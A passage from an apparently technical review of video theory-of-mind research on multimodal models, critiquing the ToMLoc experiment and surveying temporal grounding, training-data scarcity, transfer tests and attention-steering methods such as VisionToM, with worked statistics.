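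Models did worse at identifying what followed an action than what caused a reaction, while people showed the opposite pattern. Huynh and colleagues point out that consequences are harder to guess than causes because an action could lead to many different responses. But someone watching the clip doesn't have to guess, because it shows the response. The models' pattern suggests that they still rely heavily on what is likely and often fail to use what the clip shows next.

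Not every weakness in the table concerns time. The models score more than 30 points below people on shared attention, even though a single frame can often show whether two people are looking at the same object. A much smaller network built to detect gaze scored 64.7%, slightly above both models. Better frame sampling alone would probably not close this gap.

### Finding the right moment and using it

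If models miss the decisive moment, a natural remedy is to have them find it first. Many recent systems use temporal grounding, a form of localisation in which the model names the segment of video that supports its answer and then answers. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (Shu, De Min and colleagues, November 30, 2026) tested whether the answer depends on that segment.

Shu and colleagues started with four existing benchmarks on which annotators had marked the video segment relevant to each question. They took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly and deleted that segment. The model still got about 90% of them right, only slightly fewer than when they deleted a random segment of the same length. It could answer about 40% of all questions from the text alone, so the researchers attribute much of the remainder to clues elsewhere in the video. They then built a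 stricter test of 725 videos by inserting an action clip into unrelated footage and asking about that clip. When they deleted the clip, accuracy fell below 30%, with chance at 25%.

To measure how much an answer relies on the segment a model has named, they compare two deletions:

c = logit(p after deleting random segments) − logit(p after deleting the named segment)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and logit(p) is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). In the first term, p is averaged over the random deletions. They average c over all questions and divide that average by the average logit(p) on the full video. A result of 0 means the named segment matters no more than any other. A result of 1 means deleting that segment typically reduces the model to about even odds on its original answer. For example, if p is 0.9 on the full video and after random deletions but 0.6 without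 the named segment, the result is about 0.82.

Nine of the ten systems trained to name segments relied on those segments less than their base models did. One of the nine, Open-o3-Video, answered 66.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.2% for its base model. Its reliance was 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the base model, so its higher accuracy did not come from using the segments it named more.

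Correcting a wrong segment also helped more when a system relied on the segments it named. Shu and colleagues selected 128 questions on which three systems had all named the wrong segment, and gave the systems the right one. The system they had trained to depend on its segments gained 22.6 points, while Video-Thinker, an existing system, gained 1.6. Reliance fell during training when they rewarded correct answers and rose when they rewarded finding the right segment, although accuracy improved by a similar amount in both cases.

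These experiments concern actions, whereas a belief often depends on two moments far apart, but the deletion test could still work for theory of mind. Without the shot of Sally leaving, Films A and B become identical, and a viewer can't tell whether she was present when Anne moved the marble. A model that answered "basket" because it saw her leave should then become much less certain. If it remains just as confident, it is probably relying on the familiar story.

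## A training experiment on finding the relevant moment

Two years before Shu and colleagues' study, Chen and colleagues trained a model to find the relevant moment in social videos, a task they called Theory of Mind Localization (ToMLoc). After this training, Video-ChatGPT correctly answered 47.15% of questions from Social-IQ 2.0, compared with 39.61% for a version trained on the dataset's own questions and answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training specific to theory of mind makes the model better at reasoning about minds. The gain is too large to be due to chance in which questions were in the test, but the experiment lacks the controls needed to show what caused it.

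All these figures come from the 2024 preprint and may differ in the version that appeared in 2025 at IJCNN, a conference on neural networks. One of the paper's authors is Michal Kosinski, whose tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 started the dispute over written false-belief stories.

### Scoring frames by their similarity to the question

In ToMLoc as first defined, a model receives a video and a question and returns the frame most relevant to the answer. Chen and colleagues give each frame a relevance score, for which they suggest cosine similarity:

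R(f, q) = φ(f) · ψ(q) ÷ (‖φ(f)‖ × ‖ψ(q)‖)

Here φ(f) and ψ(q) are lists of numbers that summarise frame f and question q. The dot product is large when both lists have high values in the same places, and the division removes the effect of how large the values are overall. The score is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if their dot product is 0.

The score therefore measures whether a frame resembles the question, not whether it helps answer it. Chen and colleagues' Harry Potter example shows the problem. They consider the shot in which the mother hits the father indispensable. Suppose each list contains only three numbers, which record whether the boys, the father and the mother are present. The question mentions the boys and the father, so its list is (1, 1, 0).

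| Frame | List | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The father scolds the boys | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| The mother hits the father while the boys watch | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 |
| The mother and father are alone | (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 |

The frame needed to answer the question comes second because the question doesn't mention the mother. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and they may capture some of a scene's mood. But questions about mental states often depend on an event they don't mention. For example, "Where will Sally look for the marble?" doesn't mention that Sally left the room.

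The score also doesn't account for time, although Chen and colleagues argue for using video because mental states develop over time. The method compares each frame with the question separately, so shuffling the video wouldn't change any frame's score. Films A and B would get identical scores, and the method would pick the same frame from both.

To choose a set of frames, Chen and colleagues use this formula, in which F is the whole video and F′ is any selection of frames from it:

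F* = argmax over F′ ⊆ F of Σ_q max_{f ∈ F′} R(f, q)

The formula takes each question's highest score among the selected frames, adds these scores together, and returns the selection with the largest total. But adding a frame can never lower a question's highest score, so no selection can have a larger total than the complete video. In the example above, the first frame alone and all three frames together both total 1.00, so the formula does not favor the shorter selection.

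Either a limit on the number of frames or a small penalty for each frame would fix this. The mistake probably did not affect the reported accuracies, because the labels for the main experiment came from a different procedure.

### Joined clips instead of timestamps

To train a model to find the right moment, researchers need to know where that moment is. Social-IQ 2.0 has no timestamps that link questions to parts of a clip, and Chen and colleagues could not afford to have people add them. They used an easier task instead, in which they joined several clips into one long video and the model had to find the clip that a question came from.

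In their example, the joined video contains scenes from *Mrs. Doubtfire*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *Harry Potter*. One question asks why a man says "I used to", and the correct location is the *Mrs. Doubtfire* scene. Chen and colleagues call this a median-frame approximation, which suggests that they treat the middle frame of the clip as the most relevant one. But the moment when somebody realises something could fall anywhere in the clip, so in a one-minute clip it could be nearly thirty seconds from the middle.

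A model can often find the right clip by matching topics. If the question is about a father scolding some boys, the model only has to find the clip that shows boys and a man who could be their father, without detecting that the father is pretending to be angry or that the boys know it. It also doesn't need to follow the order of events, since shuffling the frames within each clip wouldn't change which clip is correct. Guo and colleagues left a similar cue in their repaired version of Social-IQ, where wrong answers taken from other videos were often about unrelated subjects.

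Notes on the project's code page, *Video Theory of Mind*, show that the researchers originally had a harder task in mind. The notes contrast asking for the frame in which a man walks into a shop with asking for the frame in which he realises that his wife has lied. Only the second request calls for theory of mind. But in the joined-clip version, both requests have the same correct answer if they are about the same clip, so this version doesn't train the model to treat them differently.

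Topic matching does not solve every question. If the question is why a woman is upset and two of the clips contain women, the model has to work out which of them looks upset. Recognising an emotion is part of theory of mind, but the model still doesn't have to explain the emotion or track what the woman knows. For the question about "I used to", the model cannot find the clip by locating those words, because in the system that Chen and colleagues describe it receives frames and the question but no sound or transcript. It might still find the clip by looking for a man talking about himself.

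The way Video-ChatGPT compresses video probably also favours matching by topic. According to the notes on the code page, the visual encoder divides each of the 100 frames into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. The system then averages these descriptions across the patches in each frame and, separately, across the frames at each patch position, which leaves 356 averages in place of 25,600 descriptions. A kitchen or a group of children appears in many patches and frames, so the averages still reflect it. A glance that changes only a few patches in one or two frames has very little effect on them.

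Researchers could make the joined-clip task much harder by using clips with the same people in the same place. Films A and B would be an extreme case, because they contain exactly the same people and objects. Sally returns with a false belief only in Film A, so a model asked to find the clip in which she looks in the wrong place would have to follow the order of the shots rather than match people and objects.

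### The reported results

Chen and colleagues began with Video-ChatGPT trained on ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities. Their preprint contains six results:

| Task | Further training or method | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clip | None | No usable answers | Not given |
| Find the clip | ToMLoc | 69.06% | Not given |
| Find the clip | Leave-Frame-Out | 77.97% | Not given |
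| Answer the question | Social-IQ 2.0 questions and answers | 39.61% | 25% |
| Answer the question | ToMLoc | 47.15% | 25% |
| Find the exact frame, using labels from GPT-4V | ToMLoc | 0.71% | 1% |

The localisation scores are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not report how many clips they joined each time. Random guessing would be right half the time with two clips of equal length and a tenth of the time with ten, so a score of 69.06% would be modest in the first case and much better in the second.

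Before ToMLoc training, the model gave nonsensical responses, so the preprint has no starting score for localisation. The model needed training to do the task at all, but some of what it learned may have been how to give a location as an answer. Chen and colleagues' relevance score would have been a better comparison. Software could calculate it for every frame in the joined video and choose the clip with the highest-scoring frame. If this method also found the right clip about 70% of the time, the trained model's score would not be evidence of reasoning about mental states.

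Leave-Frame-Out improved localisation by 8.91 points. The preprint doesn't explain how the method works, but the name suggests that it removes frames and measures how the answer changes, as Shu and colleagues later did with whole segments. The preprint also doesn't report how well this version answered questions, which would have helped test whether finding the right part of the video leads to better answers.

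The last row is closest to the task as Chen and colleagues first defined it. GPT-4V chose the relevant frames, and the model had to find exactly the same ones. The model was right 0.71% of the time, while random guessing among 100 frames would be right 1% of the time. The shortfall is small enough to be luck, so the model did about as well as guessing. Chen and colleagues call the result a "modest improvement" over the baseline, but the baseline has no score.

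It is unclear whether Chen and colleagues used GPT-4V's labels to train the model or only to test it. The text describes them as training labels, but the results table lists the model as trained on ToMLoc. If they used the labels only for testing, a model that had learned to find the right clip could not find the right moment within it. If they also trained on the labels, the training did not teach the model to find that moment.

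The scoring was also very strict. With 100 frames from a short clip, the frame next to the correct one may look almost the same. Accepting any frame within three places of the target would have been fairer and raised chance accuracy to about 7%. GPT-4V may also have chosen poor frames in the first place, and Chen and colleagues conclude that good human annotations are crucial. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't find relevant moments, but the preprint contains no evidence that it could.

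### How large the gain is compared with chance variation

The difference in question answering is 47.15 − 39.61 = 7.54 percentage points. A different selection of questions would have produced a somewhat different gain, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary. If both versions answered the 943 questions in the development set of Social-IQ 2.0, which researchers commonly use for testing, the calculation is:

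standard error = √(0.3961 × 0.6039 ÷ 943 + 0.4715 × 0.5285 ÷ 943) ≈ 0.023

The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the gain is 3.3 times its standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 3 to 12 points. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in a thousand tests.

The scores of 39.61% and 47.15% cannot each come from a single run on exactly 943 questions, because neither corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. For instance, 373 correct answers would give 39.55% and 374 would give 39.66%. Chen and colleagues may have left out some questions, perhaps because a video was no longer available. This makes little difference to the conclusion, since the gain would be more than twice its standard error on any test of at least 350 questions.

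The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. If both versions answered the same questions and tended to get the same ones right, the true error is smaller than the formula gives. But several questions share each clip, which probably makes the error larger. Neither correction is likely to be big enough for the choice of questions to explain a gain of this size.

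Variation between training runs is a more serious concern, because the same procedure can produce a better or worse model depending on the random seed. Chen and colleagues report one score for each version and no spread between runs. If repeating either kind of training typically moved its score by 3 points, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 4.2 points, or 4.8 once the sampling of questions is included. A gain of 7.54 points would be only about 1.6 times that 4.8-point variation, which is weak evidence that one kind of training is better than the other.

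### What might have caused the gain

Chen and colleagues do not report how well Video-ChatGPT answered the questions before either kind of training, so the reported numbers don't show how much each kind changed its score. If it started at 46%, ToMLoc added about one point, and training on questions and answers lowered its score by more than six. If it started at 30%, both kinds of training helped, and ToMLoc helped more.

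Later descriptions of the experiment can hide this gap. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that training on ToMLoc significantly improves performance on Social-IQ 2.0. The experiment's preprint supports only the narrower claim that the version trained on ToMLoc did better than the version trained on questions and answers.

That second version was also surprisingly weak. It had a language model with about 7 billion parameters and had trained on correct answers, but it scored far below the 63.35% that the much smaller T5-small reached on the same dataset from the answer options alone. The training method may explain this. The command on the code page for training the base model adjusts only the projection layer, over three passes through about 100,000 examples. If Chen and colleagues trained the later versions the same way, the language model's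 own weights did not change, and it had little chance to learn how people word right answers. ToMLoc looks better against such a weak version than it would against well-trained models.

The ToMLoc version also scored about 16 points below T5-small, and below the four small models that Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested. Those models had no training on the dataset and got between 51% and 56% from the questions and options alone. They are newer, though, so we can't tell from their scores what Video-ChatGPT could do without the video. Chen and colleagues could have measured this by giving both versions the questions and options with no frames, or with frames from an unrelated clip. If most of the 7.54-point gain remained, it would have little to do with watching the video.

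The model may also have seen the test clips during training. Chen and colleagues made ToMLoc from Social-IQ clips, and they do not say whether they kept the test clips out of the joined videos. If they did not, the model had practised linking the test questions to the right scenes before being tested on them. This would have given it an advantage on those clips that might not carry over to new ones, even though it would not have taught the model the right answers.

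Even a gain that came entirely from watching the video would not show that theory of mind was the important part of the training. To test this, researchers could train another version on the same joined clips with questions about objects and places, such as which clip shows someone opening a fridge. If that version improved just as much on Social-IQ 2.0, the benefit would come from practice at matching questions with scenes. Reporting scores by question type would also help. Social-IQ contains questions about intentions and attitudes, but Villa-Cueva and colleagues point out that Social Genome, a later test built on Social-IQ 2.0, was not designed to evaluate theory of mind. A gain concentrated in questions about beliefs or intentions would support Chen and colleagues' interpretation better than the same gain spread over all questions.

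In the preprint's introduction, Chen and colleagues say they will test their method on TVQA, a set of questions about television series that they classify as not about theory of mind. A similar gain on TVQA would have pointed to a general improvement in video understanding, while a much smaller one would have suggested a gain more specific to social questions. The conclusion mentions an evaluation on TVQA, but the preprint contains no results from it.

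The introduction also describes a module that represents characters' mental states as a graph and updates it as the video proceeds, using transcripts and automatic captions. This module would have dealt most directly with changing beliefs. The notes on the code page mention a network of this kind as something the researchers might add. The results table for question answering lists only versions of Video-ChatGPT, and no experiment compares the system with and without the graph. The reported scores therefore can't show whether tracking mental states helps.

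### The authors' limits and the case for the result

Chen and colleagues describe their work as an initial study. They say a major limitation is the shortage of varied, high-quality videos, which makes it harder for models to handle new situations, and that existing datasets often lack good human labels. They also report continuing problems with changes in lighting and with people or objects that block the view. They do not discuss topic matching in the joined videos or the giveaway wording in Social-IQ, which Guo and colleagues had reported a year earlier.

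They conclude that the work uncovers "emergent" theory of mind in video models, which is a stronger claim than these limits warrant. Researchers normally call an ability emergent when it appears without training aimed at it, as Kosinski did when he argued that theory of mind had emerged in GPT-4. In this experiment, the model could not do the localisation task at all until Chen and colleagues trained it to, and it answered fewer than half of the Social-IQ questions correctly afterwards.

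Still, this result does not fit well with one common explanation for gains on Social-IQ 2.0, that models learn how right answers are worded. As Chen and colleagues describe it, ToMLoc training uses clips and questions but not the answer options, so the model could not have learned this wording from it. The version that trained on right answers could have learned it, but did worse. Both versions trained on Social-IQ clips, so familiarity with this type of video is unlikely to account for the whole difference, unless one version saw many more examples than the other.

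It is plausible that practice at matching questions with scenes made the visual tokens more useful to the language model. ActivityNet contains many sports and household activities, so a model trained on it may have had little reason to connect words such as "scold" or "embarrassed" with how people look. ToMLoc could have strengthened these connections even if the model solved most of the task by matching topics. The model would then have become better at perceiving social scenes, which would help it with many Social-IQ questions, but no better at working out what the people in them believe.

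Researchers can also make joined clips from any collection of short videos with questions, without marking the relevant moments by hand. This would make it easy to repeat the experiment with a newer model, several seeds and the missing baselines.

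## Training on small video datasets and transfer to new ones

Later groups faced the same shortage of labelled video that led Chen and colleagues to join clips. Several still report gains from training, and a few have checked whether those gains hold on datasets not used in training.

### Why labelled video is scarce

Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Read the Room* why these datasets are small. Few good videos capture complicated social interactions, and labelling them is expensive because people have to infer subtle mental states and others then have to check their work. *R3-VQA*, an earlier version of the same project, shows how much labour even a small dataset takes. Participants had to complete tutorials and a quiz before submitting questions, and had to explain each question. For each clip that passed review, one of 24 experts marked when every event and mental state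 began and ended, and linked each one to its causes. A second expert then had to agree.

Making video datasets is slow even with simulators. For *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) staged household scenes in which a robot should notice that someone holds a false belief or needs help. Recording one scene took 25 to 35 minutes in one simulator and 50 to 70 in the other, because the characters had to follow a script exactly. At those rates, recording the 590 scenes would take about 250 to 690 hours, and five annotators then had to label them.

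Many of the labels also fail review. *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose 103,232 mental states of characters in feature films. Other models checked the proposals, and a human expert or a specialised model settled disagreements. Only 47% of the mental states and 26% of the proposed causal links between events passed. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably mistakes, while others may have been readings on which careful viewers would disagree.

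Copyright narrows the choice of footage further, since studios own most well-acted scenes. Niu et al. and Wei et al. both built on MovieNet, a film collection that other researchers had already released. Wei et al. give models still frames and script excerpts instead of whole films, and Niu et al. license their data for research only.

Finally, most datasets lack timestamps that link a question to the moment that answers it. In *VEGAS*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2025) made substitutes for these timestamps, some by joining unrelated clips, as in ToMLoc. To teach finer distinctions, they took two random selections of frames from the same television clip, had a model caption each, and had ChatGPT write questions that fitted only one caption. This needs no human labelling, but the questions can't cover details that the captions leave out, such as a glance.

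### Many questions about few videos

The main training sets for questions about people's behaviour and mental states are small by the standards of language models. Most of these figures come from Niu and colleagues, whose own set is called R3-FDT:

| Training set | Videos | Questions | Questions per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQ 2.0 | 1,100 | 6,200 | 6 |
| IntentQA (why people act as they do) | 3,200 | 12,000 | 4 |
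| NExT-QA (mainly actions and their causes) | 3,900 | 34,000 | 9 |
| R3-FDT | 2,812 | 41,529 | 15 |
| MindPower | About 470 | One labelled scene per video | 1 |

Researchers tend to expand datasets by adding questions rather than videos, because writing another question is easier than finding another video. But questions about the same film overlap in what they test, so a model that confuses two brothers in the film will miss many of them, and a model that has already learned the plot will get many right.

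The design effect measures this overlap. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent observations:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of questions = number of questions ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of questions per film, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same film. This correlation is 0 if two questions about one film are no more likely to have the same result than two questions about different films, and 1 if a model always gets a film's questions all right or all wrong.

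MovieGraph-ToM has about 65,600 questions from 30 films, or about 2,187 per film. Even if the correlation between results on questions from the same film is only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 2,186 × 0.01, or about 22.9, so the 65,600 questions give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. (Wei and colleagues' averages per film imply 39 films, which would raise the 2,900 to about 3,700.) With 30 films, a score of 90% on the whole set would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if all the questions were independent.

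Writing more questions about the same films would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective number approaches the number of films divided by ρ, which is 3,000 here. Doubling the number of questions per film raises it only from about 2,870 to 2,930, while doubling the number of films doubles it. Nobody has published the real correlation for this test. It could easily be higher than 0.01, because more than half of the questions are follow-ups at the third level of a question tree. At 0.05, the effective number would be about 600.

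The formula applies strictly to the precision of an average score on a test such as MovieGraph-ToM, so it is only a rough guide to the value of training data. The same reasoning holds for training, though, because the two-thousandth question about a film adds no new faces, voices or relationships. R3-FDT has fewer questions than MovieGraph-ToM but draws them from 2,812 clips. With a correlation of 0.1 within each clip, it would still be equivalent to about 17,500 independent questions, or somewhat fewer if many clips come from the same films.

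### Training on film clips and testing on other videos

If training has improved a skill that any social video requires, the model's scores should also rise on unfamiliar datasets. The gain should be largest on questions made in the same way as the training questions, and smaller on other questions, if the model has only learned patterns specific to its training dataset.

The results from Niu and colleagues partly fit both explanations. The researchers built R3-FDT from film clips that already had scripts and human annotations. They used GPT-4o to infer chains of events and mental states from this text and to write questions with one right and four wrong options. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each question against its clip, and kept only the questions in which it found no contradictions.

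They used 13,000 of the questions to train two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024. One version had supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. The other had reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A right choice earned 2 points and a wrong one −2, with 1 point added for the correct format or subtracted for an incorrect one. The method then rescales each reward:

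advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation in the group

If one of four well-formatted answers is right, the rewards are 3, −1, −1 and −1. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The reward depends only on the format and the final choice, so a right answer reached by a lucky shortcut gets the same reward as one reached by careful reasoning.

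| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3-Bench, questions by GPT-4o | 74.9% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| R3-Bench, hard questions by people | 32.0% | 42.1% | 39.9% |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | 61.5% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| IntentQA | 82.4% | 87.8% | 90.6% |

The scores before and after training are for the same type of prompt. Niu and colleagues report smaller gains on two of the tests because they subtract the higher of the two scores before training, with and without subtitles.

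The gains on Social-IQ 2.0 and IntentQA are good evidence of transfer, meaning that the improvement extends to datasets the model was not trained on. The model was trained only on film clips with questions written by GPT-4o, and it improved on other people's questions about other footage. But Social-IQ 2.0 has wording that can give away the answer, so showing how much of its gain came from the videos would require testing the model on the answer options alone, before and after training.

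The larger gain on GPT-4o's questions probably comes partly from learning patterns specific to the dataset. GPT-4o wrote both the training questions and these test questions, and in both sets the right answers are longer than the wrong ones (11.3 words against 9.9 in training, 14.4 against 12.8 in the test). A model could gain a little by preferring longer options. The supervised version overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPT-4o's questions (88.7% to 86.3%) but remained 17 points behind it on the hard questions written by people. It also did better than the reinforcement version on both parts of R3-Bench and worse on both outside datasets. That would be expected if copying answers teaches a model more of a dataset's patterns, although single runs could differ this much by chance.

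On GPT-4o's questions, supervised training reduced errors about plain events roughly as much as errors about mental states. It removed 53% of the errors about plain events, compared with 52% of those about emotions, 59% of those about beliefs and 55% of those about intentions. Only 29% of the questions in R3-FDT ask directly for a mental state, and the rest ask what happened or why.

Niu and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every question about a causal chain correctly. The model trained with reinforcement learning and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy on individual questions, but the trained model answered every question correctly for 29% of the chains, compared with 37% for Gemini and 60% for people. The trained model therefore followed the whole sequence of events and reactions less often than Gemini did.

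### Greater use of the video without a clear gain in accuracy

Li, Fei and colleagues designed VEGAS to rely less on the wording of answer options. The model selects the eight of 32 video frames most relevant to the question and passes them to Vicuna-7B, an open language model. The researchers trained the parts of VEGAS on about 240,000 examples in total, but 165,000 of these were for labeling emotions or describing sounds. For the multiple-choice test, they also trained it on Social-IQ 2.0 and compared it with Video-LLaVA, a general video model trained on the same questions.

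| Input | Video-LLaVA | VEGAS | VEGAS with all language-model weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 69.6% | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| Question and options | 77.8% | 66.2% | 47.5% |
| Question, options and video | 77.3% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Question, options, video and subtitles | 79.2% | 80.9% | 76.4% |

The headline gain of VEGAS over Video-LLaVA, from 79.2% to 80.9%, is smaller than its standard error of about 1.8 points on a test of this size. The results without video are more informative. Video-LLaVA did no better with the video than without it, while VEGAS gained 9 points from it and the fully trained version gained 26. Yet the fully trained version had the lowest final score, so choosing between these models by accuracy alone would rule out the one that depended most on the video, which is the behaviour a video test is supposed to reward.

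Accuracy may also drop sharply without video because the model always had frames during training and handles input without them poorly, even on questions it could have answered from text. Replacing the frames with those of an unrelated clip would help check this.

There is some evidence of transfer. A version with the emotion training was tested on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations. It named the right emotion 35.8% of the time from video and subtitles, compared with 16.6% for Video-LLaVA and 25.0% for Video-ChatGPT. IEMOCAP was not in its training mix, but the model had been trained to label emotions on several other collections. Another version, trained only to select frames and without any Social-IQ questions, did not improve on the multiple-choice test. It scored 60.0%, while Video-LLaVA without extra training scored 60.6%.

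### Gains on a dataset's own test

MindPower provides much less direct evidence about transfer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four fifths of their 590 scenes and tested it on the rest. For each scene, the model has to describe what it sees, state the beliefs, desires and intentions involved, and list actions for the robot, such as opening the fridge. They used supervised training first, then reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching the annotators' sequence of steps.

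The untrained model produced 0.2% of the reference actions. The share rose to 10.5% after supervised training and 15.4% after both training stages, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o. Part of the improvement came from learning what counts as an action, since several untrained models proposed steps such as "identify" that the robot cannot carry out. People matched only 26.3% of the reference actions, probably because there are many sensible ways to help someone.

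On one measure of similarity to the annotators' text, the trained model scored higher than the nine trained human participants, by 49.1 to 47.7 for beliefs and 40.2 to 34.6 for decisions. The model is more likely to have learned the annotators' phrasing than to have understood the scenes better than the participants did. The random split makes that phrasing easier to learn, because the training and test scenes share the same eight home layouts and 16 characters. Keeping one simulator, or one type of false-belief story, out of training would better test what the model learned.

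Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, report gains on 24 tasks covering emotions, humour and sarcasm in videos and images. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write out mental states before answering, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy at detecting sarcasm, a task with two possible answers, rose from 53% to 60% after supervised training and to 70% after reinforcement learning. On facial expressions, it rose from 65% to 69% and then 77%.

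Gains this broad would be hard to get just by learning one dataset's wording. But the 24 tasks come from existing datasets, and a gain on a task counts as transfer only if the training data came from a different dataset. Luo and colleagues used the official test portions, which keeps the test questions out of training but doesn't remove patterns shared by a dataset's training and test portions.

Their comparison of rewards also shows how much a score can depend on format. Without the reward for correctly structured output, the average on the simplest group of tasks fell from 65.8% to 56.2%, because the model stopped writing answers in a form the scoring software could read. Researchers who compare a trained model with an untrained one should therefore check how many of the untrained model's errors are formatting failures.

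### Training without mental-state labels

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, avoid the labelling problem altogether. Their model watches someone act and proposes several explanations, each with a probability. The reward depends on how well these explanations account for the observed actions, so nobody has to say what the person was really thinking. This turns the Bayesian calculation for the food trucks into a training signal:

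R = Σ qᵢ × log(P(actions | mᵢ, situation) × P(mᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a proposed mental state, qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it, and P(mᵢ) is its prior plausibility. The last term rewards the model for spreading probability over several mental states.

Suppose someone takes two plates from a cupboard. The model generates two explanations, setting the table and tidying the cupboard, which are equally likely beforehand. If the action has a probability of 0.6 under the first explanation and 0.15 under the second, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 that the person is setting the table.

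| Probability for setting the table | Reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.20 |
| 80% | −0.98 |
| 100% | −1.20 |

The reward is highest at the correct 80%, so both indecision and overconfidence cost the model something.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues used this method to train small multimodal models in a grid world, where someone wants to put two coloured blocks together, and in a simulated household. The models beat methods that do the Bayesian calculation at test time, and needed much less computation. They also helped human users in real time.

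The method is promising because recordings of behaviour are far more plentiful than labelled mental states. However, it needs a good estimate of how likely an action is, given a mental state. A planning program can supply this for someone carrying blocks through a grid, and a language model supplied it in the household environment. To interpret a glance at a family dinner, a language model would have to estimate how likely an embarrassed person is to look down, and the trained model would learn its mistakes. The reward also can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the actions equally well and were equally plausible beforehand. Success in these two environments is evidence that models can learn to infer goals without labels, but it doesn't show whether the skill transfers to film or to emotions.

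### Evidence on transfer from written stories

The most direct test of transfer used text, not video. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on every combination of three datasets, using 900 examples from each. HiToM has template stories about people moving objects, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult.

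Each model improved greatly on the kind of question it was trained on. Accuracy on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, for example, rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. None improved significantly on OpenToM, which the researchers had kept out of training. The seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on it, while the original model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step. Training on ExploreToM lowered one model's score on FANToM to 14.5%.

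Changing the form of the answer removed most of the gain. No trained model scored above 45.9% at listing which characters in a FANToM conversation knew a particular fact, compared with 43.0% for the original model. A model that had learned to track who was present for each part of a conversation should have improved at both tasks.

HiToM produced an even stranger pattern. Its questions range from first-order beliefs to fourth-order ones, as in what Anne thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora believes. Sarangi and Salam trained on the first three orders only:

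| Order of belief | Original model, reasoning step by step | After training on orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The trained model did better with every extra layer, even though each one should make the reasoning harder. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had found statistical patterns in the templates, so its high fourth-order score may not show generalisation.

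This is strong evidence that large gains can come from learning patterns specific to a dataset, although it comes from one small model and at most a few thousand examples. Niu and colleagues used more questions and more varied material, which may explain why some of their gain transferred.

Other studies are more favourable to targeted training. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training by 6.0% on stories, 2.1% on conversations and 10.6% on multimodal tasks. On OpenToM, the clearest improvement was on questions about a character's attitude, which Sarangi and Salam had left out of their test, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. But an advantage over supervised training doesn't by itself show transfer, since one model can beat another on a dataset that both were trained on.

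Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained language models to write short if-then rules that link what a person perceives to what they will do. This worked better than supervised training or ordinary written reasoning on four benchmarks. Rules from the larger models also raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini, which had not had the training. This gain could not come from habits stored only in the larger models' weights, so the rules themselves must contain something useful. They might contain a general principle about perception and action, or they might only point to the right answer for one story. Testing GPT-4o-mini with the same rules on a new story, in which the character sees something different, would distinguish these possibilities.

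## Gains from changing a model's attention or its prompt

Some methods raise scores without changing the model's weights. One adds a correction to the model's internal activity while it answers, and another gives it more structured instructions. Both need far less labelled data than fine-tuning. They can also show whether a model has information about a scene that it normally fails to use.

### How VisionToM corrects a model

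Liu and colleagues developed VisionToM, which they presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It works on attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Each head outputs a list of 128 numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Show the model clean and disturbed versions of the same video. The disturbance consists of small pixel changes, calculated to make the right answer less likely. For each head, subtract the output for the disturbed video from the output for the clean one, and average over many clips. The result is the visual vector.
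2. Keep the video the same and give the model the right answer in one run and wrong answers in others. Record each head's output.
3. Train a simple classifier on each head to tell clean video from disturbed video, and another to tell right answers from wrong ones. Select the heads with the most accurate classifiers.
4. Group the outputs for wrong answers into clusters. For each cluster, train a small network to calculate what must be added to turn the output for a wrong answer into the output for the right one. This addition is the answer vector.
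5. Add both vectors to the outputs of the selected heads while the model answers new questions.

In simplified notation, the last step is:

T′ = T + Σₕ (Aₕ + α × Δₕ) × Wₕ

Δₕ = visual vectorₕ + answer vectorₕ

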